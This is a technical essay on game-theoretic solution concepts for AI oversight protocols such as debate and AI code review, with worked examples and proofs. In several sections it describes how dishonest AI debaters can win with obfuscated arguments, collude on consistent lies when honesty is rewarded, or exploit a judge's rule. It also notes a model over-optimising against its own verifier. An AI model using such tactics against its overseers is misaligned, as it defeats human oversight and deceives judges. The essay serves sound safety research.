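# Choosing a solution concept for oversight games with two AI agents and a human judge

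## The game, the four solution concepts, and what "moving first" can mean

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them. In one family of proposals, two AI agents argue, or one checks the other, and a human judge decides which to believe. The judge does not have to do the work or find its flaws alone, because each agent can gain by exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers usually express this claim in game-theoretic terms, saying that the agents will be truthful "at equilibrium". But game theory has several kinds of equilibrium, which rest on different assumptions about who commits to what and who sees it, so the same rules can be safe under one kind and unsafe under another.

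Code review is a concrete case. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that checks every pull request, the bundle of changes that someone proposes to add to a shared codebase. OpenAI's coding model, Codex, writes some pull requests entirely. The reviewer comments on 36% of those, and 46% of the comments lead the author to change the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar system. A team of agents reviews nearly every pull request at the company, but approval is "still a human call". According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, the findings neither approve nor block a change.

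The game has three players. The writer and the reviewer are the two debaters, the agents that address the judge, and the judge is the human who accepts or rejects the change. Each player has a policy, which is a complete plan for every situation. A trained model's policy is whatever its weights make it do. At OpenAI, the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. They still count as two players if they receive separate rewards, though Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks.

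The protocol, meaning the rules of the interaction, sets who speaks when, what the judge sees and how the players earn rewards. The rewards largely determine whether the players' interests conflict. OpenAI's team wants a reviewer whose findings are worth the human checking time and false alarms they bring, so the writer and the reviewer can both do well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which each debater maximises its own chance of winning the verdict. This game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss.

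The judge is harder to classify than the debaters. In the debate proposal, the judge follows instructions written in advance, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing, so the judge is part of the rules and only the debaters make choices. In other models, a designer commits to the judge's rule before the agents act. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), for example, a principal commits to the probability of auditing each report. The judge may also adapt. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train the judge, which they call a verifier, together with the agent that tries to persuade it. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a human decides whether to delegate a task after hearing from the AI, and plays a best response, the policy that earns her the most given the AI's policy. A human judge can come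 to adapt in this way without anyone intending it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which would be a judge adapting to a run of good reports.

### The solution concepts

A solution concept is a rule that determines which combinations of policies count as outcomes of a game. Players 1 and 2 choose policies $x$ and $y$ and receive payoffs $u_1(x,y)$ and $u_2(x,y)$. A policy may be mixed, meaning it assigns probabilities to actions instead of specifying a single action.

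Minimax starts from pessimism. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will do whatever hurts player 1 most, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's theorem of 1928 gives

$$\max_x \min_y u_1(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u_1(x,y).$$

The left side is the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Their common value is the minimax value. In a game that is not zero-sum, the left side is still player 1's guarantee, but player 2 may have no interest in pushing player 1 down to it.

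A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no player gains by changing its own alone:

$$u_1(x^*,y^*) \ge u_1(x,y^*) \quad\text{and}\quad u_2(x^*,y^*) \ge u_2(x^*,y) \quad\text{for all } x, y.$$

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. He also noted that each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, but can differ between equilibria in other games. If an oversight game is not zero-sum, a claim about "the" equilibrium therefore needs an argument that there is only one, or that all of them are acceptable.

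In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response that the leader has foreseen:

$$x^* \in \arg\max_x u_1\big(x, b(x)\big), \quad\text{where } b(x) \in \arg\max_y u_2(x,y).$$

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) requires that the leader cannot backtrack and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. A Stackelberg model must also specify who leads. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater leads and the other follows. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), one advocate fixes a policy, the opposing advocate sees it and replies with another, and the receiver, who corresponds to the judge, responds last to both. By contrast, an inspector who announces an audit rate in advance moves first.

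Correlated equilibrium drops an assumption that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, made explicit, namely that each participant acts without communicating with the others. A shared random signal now sends each player a private recommendation, and nobody gains by disobeying. If $p(s,t)$ is the probability that the signal recommends action $s$ to player 1 and $t$ to player 2, the condition for player 1 is

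$$\sum_t p(s,t)\,\big[u_1(s,t)-u_1(s',t)\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every recommended } s \text{ and every alternative } s',$$

and player 2 has a matching one. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates it with the game of chicken. Two players who both yield get 6 each. If one yields and the other does not, they get 2 and 7, and if neither yields both get 0. The Nash equilibria pay (2, 7), (7, 2), or 4⅔ each when both players mix. Now let a signal pick one of the three non-zero outcomes with equal probability and tell each player only its own part. A player told to yield expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from refusing. A player told not to yield knows that the other will yield, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. Both obey, and each earns 5 on average, more than in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

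A weaker version, coarse correlated equilibrium, lets a player decide only whether to ignore the signal altogether, before seeing the recommendation. The inequality then sums over player 1's recommendations as well:

$$\sum_{s,t} p(s,t)\,\big[u_1(s,t)-u_1(s',t)\big] \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } s'.$$

Games with ordered moves often call for one refinement of Nash equilibrium. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to remain an equilibrium from every point $h$ of the game onward, including points that play never reaches:

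$$u_1(x^*,y^* \mid h) \ge u_1(x,y^* \mid h) \quad\text{for every } h \text{ and every } x,$$

and likewise for player 2. This rules out threats that a player would not carry out when the moment came.

Conitzer points out that a Stackelberg equilibrium is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a larger game that opens with the leader publicly choosing a policy. On that view, Nash and Stackelberg are one idea applied to two games. He accepts this but still defends studying Stackelberg policies separately, partly because the larger game has infinitely many opening moves, one for each possible mix of actions, which obscures the structure that makes the answer easy to compute. For oversight, the equivalence suggests that much of the dispute over which concept to use is about the facts of the set-up, namely who fixes a policy, when they fix it, and who can respond to it.

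### Three meanings of "first"

Papers on oversight games use "first" for at least three different things.

The order of commitment is the order in which players fix their policies, and it determines who is the Stackelberg leader. For trained models, it is the order in which their weights are frozen. Anil and colleagues use "order of play" this way and distinguish it from when the players learn which problem they face.

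The order of answers is the order in which debaters announce the positions they will defend. A debater who hears the other's answer first can choose their own in response. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob replies with Bali. If the debate ends there, Alice can win only if she has named the best destination, because otherwise Bob could name a better one.

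The order of arguments is the order in which the debaters speak after the answers are given. The second speaker has heard what the first said but has not seen the first speaker's policy, which includes everything that speaker would have said in reply to other moves. Subgame perfection accounts for this turn-taking, but speaking first does not make a debater a Stackelberg leader.

In code review, the agent that speaks first need not be the leader. The writer always speaks first, because there is nothing to review until the code exists. But if a laboratory freezes a reviewer and then trains the writer against it, the reviewer is the leader even though it speaks second. The writer never reads the reviewer's policy, but it is repeatedly rewarded according to that policy, and with enough training its behaviour approaches a best response. If the leader's policy is poor, a follower that responds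 well to it can still produce bad output. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator that over-optimises against its training-time verifier may learn overly cautious or stylised output that people find frustrating to review.

Moves are simultaneous when neither player sees the other's choice before making its own, even if one player moves earlier in time. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. Overman and Bayati make these choices simultaneous because people cannot watch every decision in real time, so they in effect decide whether to oversee without knowing what the AI is about to do. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) specifies in full what each player knows. Both see the current state and the proposed action, each also has private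 information, and the human decides whether she is willing to oversee without knowing whether the AI has asked.

### A worked example: trust or check

A game with one agent and one judge is enough to show how the order of commitment affects the payoffs. Leaving out the second debater isolates the judge's role. The judge either trusts the agent's work or checks it, and the agent either is honest or cheats. Each cell gives the judge's payoff, then the agent's.

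| | Agent is honest | Agent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trusts | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Judge checks | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Checking wastes one unit of the judge's effort if the work is honest. If the agent cheated, checking reduces the damage by one unit and leaves the agent with nothing. Economists and mathematicians have long studied such games as inspection games. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists applications including arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion.

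Let the judge check with probability $p$. Against an honest agent the judge earns $2p + 3(1-p) = 3-p$. Against a cheat the judge earns $1\cdot p + 0\cdot(1-p) = p$. Since $p$ is at most 1, the worst-case payoff is always $p$. The judge maximizes it by always checking ($p = 1$), which guarantees a payoff of 1.

Now suppose both players choose at once. No pair of definite actions is stable, because one player always prefers to switch. If the judge trusts, the agent prefers to cheat (2 against 1). If the agent cheats, the judge prefers to check (1 against 0). If the judge checks, the agent prefers honesty (1 against 0), and if the agent is honest, the judge prefers to trust (3 against 2). So both must randomize, and a player randomizes only when its two actions give it the same expected payoff. If the judge checks with probability $p$, the agent gets 1 from honesty and $2(1-p)$ from cheating,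 which are equal at $p = 1/2$. If the agent cheats with probability $q$, the judge gets $3(1-q)$ from trusting and $2(1-q) + q = 2-q$ from checking, which are equal at $q = 1/2$. This is the only Nash equilibrium. The judge gets $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$, and the agent gets 1.

Now suppose the judge commits to a checking rate $p$ that the agent sees. The agent cheats if $p$ is below one half, and the judge gets $p$, which is less than 0.5. The agent is honest if $p$ is above one half, and the judge gets $3-p$, which is less than 2.5 but approaches it as $p$ falls towards one half. The agent is indifferent if $p$ is exactly one half, and the judge gets $3 - 1/2 = 2.5$ if the agent then chooses honesty.

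Very little depends on the assumption that the agent breaks ties in the judge's favour. As von Stengel explains, a leader who feared the opposite choice could check slightly more often. If the judge checks 51% of the time, the agent earns 1 from honesty and 0.98 from cheating, and the judge gets 2.49.

The judge checks half the time both in the Nash equilibrium and under commitment. It earns one unit more under commitment only because the agent never cheats there, whereas in the Nash equilibrium the agent cheats half the time. The simultaneous game needs that much cheating to stay in equilibrium, because a judge facing a more honest agent would stop checking, which a committed judge cannot do. The agent earns 1 in both cases. Von Stengel proves the result for every two-by-two game with this circle of preferences, provided that the leader prefers the honest reply when its mix leaves the follower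 indifferent.

The judge's commitment must be binding. A judge who has only promised to check would rather trust after seeing that the agent is honest, and an agent that foresees this will not believe the promise. Von Stengel imagines an inspector who uses a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. The result must also stay hidden until the agent has acted. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mix differs from randomising over which action to commit to. If the judge tosses a coin and announces the result, the agent is honest after "check" and cheats after "trust", so the judge averages $(2+0)/2 = 1$, compared with 2 from announcing "check" every time.

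Suppose the agent commits first to a cheating rate of one half and the judge follows. The judge then gets 1.5 whatever it does. If it trusts, the agent earns $1/2 \times 1 + 1/2 \times 2 = 1.5$, which is more than in the Nash equilibrium, and the agent keeps the whole advantage of going first.

A shared signal does not help the judge in this game. Let $TH$, $TC$, $CH$ and $CC$ be the probabilities of trust and honest, trust and cheat, check and honest, and check and cheat. The judge follows the signal only if $TH \ge TC$ and $CC \ge CH$, and the agent only if $CH \ge TH$ and $TC \ge CC$. Together these give $TH \ge TC \ge CC \ge CH \ge TH$, so all four are one quarter, which is the Nash equilibrium again. Conitzer describes the Stackelberg problem as the same set of inequalities without the leader's. Commitment removes the judge's two inequalities because the judge no longer has to prefer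 the planned action at the moment of choice. The judge can then set $TH$ and $CH$ to one half each and get a payoff of 2.5.

All this assumes that the judge knows the agent's payoffs, which alone determine the critical checking rate. If the agent's payoff from undetected cheating were 3 instead of 2, the critical rate would rise to two thirds. A judge still committed to checking half the time would then face an agent that always cheats, and would get 0.5, less than the judge can guarantee by always checking.

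### What a solution concept is for

Researchers ask solution concepts to do at least four jobs, and a concept that suits one of them may be wrong for another.

Prediction is the most familiar use of a solution concept. Aumann found the case for Nash equilibrium as a prediction puzzling, because player 1 has reason to play its part only if it expects player 2 to do so, and player 2 is in the same position. His answer was that players who start from common prior beliefs and each maximise expected payoff given their information end up in a correlated equilibrium. Trained networks need not reason about each other in this way, so a prediction about them has to rest on how training changes their policies. Overman and Bayati supply such an argument for Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its own policy. In these games, players who each improve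 their own payoff step by step reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Even then, there may be several equilibria to choose from. *The Confidence Game* has, for some beliefs about the AI, one equilibrium in which the human delegates only after a favourable report and another in which the human delegates whatever the report.

A designer may instead use a concept as a target, choosing rewards and an order of commitment so that the equilibria have the properties she wants. Two such properties, taken from the theory of proof systems, are completeness (a debater can make correct claims win) and soundness (no debater can make a false claim win). *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves that when the judge leads, every Stackelberg equilibrium of its game has both. Such a proof does not show whether anyone can find the equilibrium. Conitzer shows that an efficient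 algorithm can compute the leader's best commitment when there is one follower. A judge facing two debaters has two followers, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* cites a result that the general problem is already hard with two.

A judge who wants a worst-case guarantee may choose a different policy. In the trust-or-check game, a judge who commits to checking 51% of the time earns 2.49 if the agent responds as its payoffs suggest, but only 0.51 if it cheats regardless. A judge who always checks earns 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. Checking 51% of the time is the better choice for someone who trusts the model of the agent, while someone who fears that training has produced an agent with other aims should always check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* takes a middle position by guaranteeing the principal's performance at the worst equilibrium, which need not be a truthful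 one. This protects the principal if a bad equilibrium comes about, but not if agents fail to play a best response.

The last job is to test a system that already exists. Here the useful quantity is exploitability, how much a player could gain by switching to a best response against the others' present policies. For player 2 it is

$$\max_{y'} u_2(x,y') - u_2(x,y).$$

Anil and colleagues run a similar test when they freeze the trained verifier and optimise messages directly to convince it, and they report that the protocol still works. Suppose that training in the trust-or-check game stops with a judge who checks 40% of the time and an agent that has always been honest. The judge's payoff is 2.6. But cheating would give the agent $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ instead of 1, so its exploitability is 0.2, and more training could well lead it to cheat. The best response is easy to work out in a game this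 small, but with language models the tester has to train or search for one, and may find no gain only because the search was too weak.

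## Proofs with a fixed judge: when minimax and Nash give the same answer

The choice of solution concept matters least when the judge's rule is fixed in advance and each debater wants only to win. The judge then makes no strategic choices, which leaves a two-player zero-sum game between the debaters. The first proofs about debate assume this setting, as does the original claim that debaters will be honest at equilibrium.

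### The debate game of 2018

In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, both agents see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The agents then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The exchange matters mainly during training, and afterwards an agent can simply give its answer.

In the holiday debate, after Bob suggests Bali, Alice can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway, because that would concede that Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. That line is evidence about the rest of the tree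 only if both agents chose their best moves, so the proposal needs a claim about equilibrium.

The claim rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues think has to be tested empirically in each setting. If it holds, they hope that in all Nash equilibria both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They refer to Nash equilibria rather than optimal play partly because they also consider versions in which the agents speak simultaneously.

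They do not prove that hope, but they prove a result about an idealised debate in which an efficient algorithm replaces the human judge. One of their examples is counting the primes up to a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and this continues until the disputed range contains a single number, which the judge tests. In all, the judge does some additions and one primality test. Bob can always catch a false total, and he has no winning reply to a true one.

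The general theorem covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. For any such problem, one can choose an efficient judge so that optimal play gives the right answer. This result depends on being able to choose the judge, and a human judge comes with habits, including belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, and leave open whether people are above it.

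### Why the concepts agree

Let $u(x,y)$ be debater 1's payoff, so that debater 2 gets $-u(x,y)$. If $(x^*,y^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $x^*$ is the best policy against $y^*$, and $y^*$ is the most damaging policy against $x^*$. Hence

$$\min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;\le\; \max_x u(x,y^*) = u(x^*,y^*) = \min_y u(x^*,y) \;\le\; \max_x \min_y u(x,y).$$

But the right-hand end can never exceed the left-hand end, because a player does at least as well choosing after seeing the other's policy as choosing before. All the terms are therefore equal, so every Nash equilibrium gives the minimax value, and each of its two policies guarantees that value whatever the other player does. Conversely, two policies that each guarantee the value form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching. By von Neumann's theorem, such policies exist in any finite zero-sum game if the players can randomise.

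In the Stackelberg version, the follower maximises $-u$, which means minimising $u$. The leader must therefore find $\max_x \min_y u(x,y)$, the same problem a maximin player solves. Conitzer notes that the definition of a Stackelberg policy generalises that of a maximin policy. Tie-breaking, which complicated the trust-or-check game, does not matter here, because whenever the follower is indifferent, the leader is too. The follower's policy may still fall outside the equilibrium set, because many replies are equally good against a leader that nobody can exploit, and some of them would lose to a different opponent.

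Equilibrium policies are also interchangeable. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves that the Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the pairs of minimax policies, so any equilibrium policy for one debater forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. Two debaters trained separately therefore do not have to coordinate on the same equilibrium. In games that are not zero-sum, they might have to, and a mismatch could leave both worse off.

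The agreement between minimax and Nash does not make the debaters honest. In a symmetric debate, each side wins half the time at equilibrium whether both tell the truth or both tell equally persuasive lies, so the value of the game doesn't show whether they are honest. Because equilibrium policies are interchangeable, a lying policy that guarantees this value forms an equilibrium with every equilibrium policy of the opponent, including the honest ones. So all Nash equilibria are honest exactly when no lying policy can guarantee the value, which depends on the judge's rule.

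### Solving the arguments first, then the answers

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) show how to calculate this dependence. They model the judge as a set of parameters that determine the rules and payoffs, rather than as a player. The debaters see the true state of the world, choose answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ simultaneously, and then argue in turn. The judge can check one piece of evidence before the debaters receive their zero-sum rewards. The winner's answer becomes the outcome of the debate, and its distance from the true answer is the debate error. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every Nash equilibrium and every state of the world.

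We solve the game backwards, starting with the argument phase. Once both debaters have given their answers, this phase is a zero-sum game in which both see every move, so it has a value $v(a_1,a_2)$ that both can foresee. This reduces the answer phase to a table with one row and one column for each possible answer and these values as the payoffs. If a coin toss decides who argues first and the judge treats both debaters alike, the table is symmetric, meaning $v(a_2,a_1) = -v(a_1,a_2)$.

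Kovařík and Carey apply the method to what they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the question concerns a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater gets $N$ arguments. The judge averages the number over all worlds that fit the revealed features, ignoring the fact that the debaters picked those features strategically. If $\hat f$ is her final estimate, debater 1 receives

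$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

so a debater gains by being close to the estimate and by the opponent being far from it. The debater with the higher answer argues the estimate up and the other argues it down. Let $L$ be the final estimate when the downward side argues second, and $H$ the final estimate when the upward side does. Arguing second is never a disadvantage, so $L \le H$. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between $L$ and $H$. The truth does not appear in this condition at all. The debaters' best answers depend only on where the judge will end up.

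### An equilibrium with a wrong answer

Suppose a plan is safe only if it passes ten checks, the judge initially gives each check an independent 50% chance of passing, and each debater can reveal three results. The plan passes all ten, so the correct answer is 1. The debater arguing for safety reveals three passes, and its opponent reveals facts unrelated to the plan. Seven checks remain unknown, so the judge's final estimate is $(1/2)^7 = 1/128$, regardless of who speaks first.

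Both $L$ and $H$ are then $1/128$, and the only optimal answer is that the plan is almost certainly unsafe. If one debater answers truthfully while the other answers $1/128$, the truthful one receives $-127/128$. The debaters have reached the unique equilibrium answer without making a false statement about any check, yet the debate error is over 99%. Minimax, Nash and Stackelberg all select this outcome.

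This example favours the "unsafe" side, because proving safety takes ten facts and casting doubt takes none. Kovařík and Carey also construct a question that favours neither side. They ask whether an odd number of features have the value 1, when there is one more relevant feature than a single debater can reveal. Until every feature is known, the judge thinks odd and even are equally likely. Either debater can keep her undecided by withholding features, so the optimal answer is one half in every world, although the truth is always 0 or 1. Both failures disappear if each debater has enough arguments to reveal every relevant feature without the other's help. With ten statements each in the safety example, the truthful debater could prove its case whatever the other did.

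The gap between $L$ and $H$ gives a partial test for such failures. When the debaters' optimal answers differ, the second debater's payoff is the distance between those answers. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, this is a sign that the debate is far from truth-promoting. The absence of a change doesn't show that the debate is truth-promoting, since reversing the order in the safety example changes nothing and the answer is still wrong.

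Irving and colleagues observed similar failures in a small experiment with handwritten digits. They trained a classifier to recognise digits from six pixels and used it, unchanged, as the judge. The two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater always defended the correct digit, and the other could pick any wrong one. Both chose their moves by an extensive search with access to the judge, so their play was fairly close to optimal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, while the judge's accuracy with six random pixels was 59.4%.

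The liar won on the remaining 11.1%, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels. This rule kept an honest debater from disproving an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

### Guarantees against every opponent

The 2018 theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which hides a possible advantage for liars. A dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument so complicated that the honest one would need exponential time to find the flaw. Later work on prover-estimator debate also took up this problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge far less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

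They state their guarantee without mentioning equilibrium. Debater A defends a claim and debater B disputes it. Let $A$ and $B$ be the honest policies that the protocol prescribes, and let $A'$ and $B'$ be any policies whatever. For some $c > 1/2 > s$, the protocol must satisfy

$$\min_{B'} \Pr[\text{judge accepts} \mid A, B'] \ge c \quad\text{if the claim is true,}$$

$$\max_{A'} \Pr[\text{judge accepts} \mid A', B] \le s \quad\text{if the claim is false.}$$

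The first condition is completeness and the second is soundness. Both are minimax statements because each gives a payoff that the honest side secures against every opponent. So if the honest policy guarantees A a winning probability of $c$, every Nash equilibrium gives A a winning probability of at least $c$.

The guarantee also helps when training stops short of equilibrium. Suppose neither debater could raise its winning probability by more than 0.05 by changing policy. If A switched to the honest policy, it would win true claims with probability at least $c$, so it must already be winning them with probability at least $c - 0.05$. Irving and colleagues hoped that play near equilibrium would be honest too, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument". The bound partly supports that hope, since it covers the verdict but not each statement in the debate. It also assumes that the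 honest policy is among the alternatives considered for A, and a weak search for a best response may miss it.

In the simplest protocols, A writes out a whole computation, B points to one step as a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. Human judgement is less predictable than a computation, so the main theorem lets it be random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A predicts that a human rater would find a clear methodological flaw in a particular study with probability 3/4. If B challenges the prediction, several raters examine the study, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

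Where the computation depends on chance, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol keeps the fractional part of their sum. The result is uniform as long as one of the numbers is uniform and independent of the other. This would fail if one debater could see the other's number before choosing its own.

The theorem guarantees $c = 3/5$ and $s = 2/5$, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of human judgements needed depends on how strongly small shifts in individual judgements can change the final answer. If that sensitivity is bounded, so is the number of judgements, however long the computation. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. It also defines a claim as true if a long, careful human review would accept it, so if the reviewers share a mistaken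 belief, the protocol reproduces their mistake with little human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgements are wrong on some questions.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use the strictest version of the same idea. Nothing is random, and the honest debater must be able to force the correct verdict against any strategy. If the correct answer is 1, the debater who defends 1 must have a winning reply at every turn:

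$$\forall \alpha_1\, \exists \beta_1 \cdots \forall \alpha_k\, \exists \beta_k : \; M(x,\alpha,\beta) = 1.$$

Here $x$ is the input, the $\alpha$'s are the opponent's messages, the $\beta$'s are the honest debater's replies, and $M$ is the judge's verdict. When the correct answer is 0, the roles reverse. Because the messages alternate and both debaters see them all, for any input and judge exactly one side can force a win. Minimax and Nash therefore agree even if neither debater can randomise.

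The 2026 paper uses this concept to study how much the judge has to read. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, the other points to a gate, and the judge reads that pointer plus three bits. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem an efficient judge can decide by debate, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and whether the result holds for realistic debaters is an open problem.

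### What breaks the agreement

**Deterministic policies.** In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better, and the value is 0. Now suppose that player 1 must commit to a definite side and player 2 sees it. Player 2 shows the opposite side, and player 1 loses 1 instead of 0. If player 2 has to commit first, player 1 wins 1. So with deterministic policies

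$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = -1 \;<\; 1 = \min_y \max_x u(x,y),$$

and if the players choose simultaneously there is no Nash equilibrium at all. A leader who may commit to even odds gets back to 0, as long as the toss stays hidden.

A debate where the agents only take turns avoids this problem, since a policy that wins against every reply still wins after the opponent has seen it. The problem returns when the agents answer simultaneously. Kovařík and Carey note that if the speaking order is fixed instead of random, the second speaker should toss a coin between the answers $L$ and $H$. The second speaker can pull the judge's estimate towards its own answer, so it wants the two answers to be far apart, while the first speaker wants them to match. If the last speaker can swing the judge all the way from 0 to 1, the coin toss earns the second speaker 1/2 on average. If the second speaker's answer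 were predictable, the first speaker would match it every time and the second speaker would earn nothing.

**Limited policy classes.** Neural networks can represent random policies, but a given architecture may not be able to represent every mixture of the policies it can learn. Suppose the players in matching pennies can show heads only 80% or 20% of the time. Whichever the leader picks, the follower picks the other, and the leader loses 0.36 on average. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. The usual minimax theorems require that a player can blend any two of its policies into a third, and the set of functions a network can represent may lack this property.

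Gidel and colleagues' main result is that, for a broad class of zero-sum games between neural networks, a single pair of networks can come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. The proof first finds an equilibrium among mixtures of networks, then shows that a fairly small mixture is nearly as good, and finally that one larger network can imitate the small mixture. This suggests that which debater commits to a strategy first should matter less as the debaters' networks get larger, although the theorem proves only that such networks exist, not that training finds them. Gidel and colleagues also define equilibrium relative to what the players' networks can represent, so if neither debater can find the flaw in a certain lie, telling that lie can be an equilibrium even though a more capable debater could expose it.

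Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both appear honest, because the game would no longer be zero-sum and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. Minimax and Nash can then give different answers, as in the following example. Two debaters have each told a lie, and each can expose the other's lie or stay silent. A debater who exposes a silent opponent gains 1, and the opponent loses 1. If both expose or both stay silent, neither wins, but two silent debaters look honest and each receives a bonus of 2.

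| | Debater 2 exposes | Debater 2 stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 exposes | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Debater 1 stays silent | −1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Without the bonus, exposing is better whatever the other debater does, so all the concepts predict that both lies will be exposed. With the bonus, minimax still recommends exposing, which guarantees a payoff of 0. Nash equilibrium permits mutual exposure, mutual silence and a mixed equilibrium. The Stackelberg solution is mutual silence, because a leader who commits to silence makes it the follower's best reply and gets 2, so commitment here helps the debaters but harms the judge.

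If the bonus were 0.5, exposing a silent opponent would still give a debater a higher payoff than joining the silence, and the honest outcome would remain the solution under every concept. Minimax and Nash also partly agree in some games that are not zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies a defender who protects a set of targets against an attacker, and proves that the defender's minimax policies are exactly her Nash policies even when her losses do not equal the attacker's gains. The proof depends on the structure of those games, so it does not carry over to debaters with mixed motives.

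## Proofs in which one debater commits first: prover-estimator debate

In the proofs so far, the honest debater has a policy that works against every opponent, so it does not matter who commits first. Prover-estimator debate is also a zero-sum game with a fixed judge, but in its equilibrium theorem one debater is the leader, who commits first. This is because *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* limits both debaters' computing power, and a debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where.

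### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Take a number $N$ that is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows $N$ is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of $N$ into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and in the 2018 game the opponent has to say which. Without unlimited computing power, the opponent cannot factor $N$, so it can only guess. If the factor is equally likely to lie in any range, the guess is right one time in ten. The dishonest debater then splits the disputed range into ten again. After three splits, the chance that the opponent has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a thousand.

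Barnes and Christiano described this "obfuscated arguments" problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people on physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. To do this, a debater supports the wrong answer with a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that it can easily prove its case, though even the debater doesn't know which premises are false.

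The honest debater can reply that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. Checking individual steps will rarely help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the obfuscated one is also correct. If she accepts the reply, she will reject many good arguments, and if she doesn't, she will believe lies. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could support only arguments small or robust enough for random checks to expose a flaw. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making a debater write out the whole argument, which can be very long.

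### The protocol

Prover-estimator debate gives the second debater, the estimator, an easier job. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The prover has to point out a probability that is wrong.

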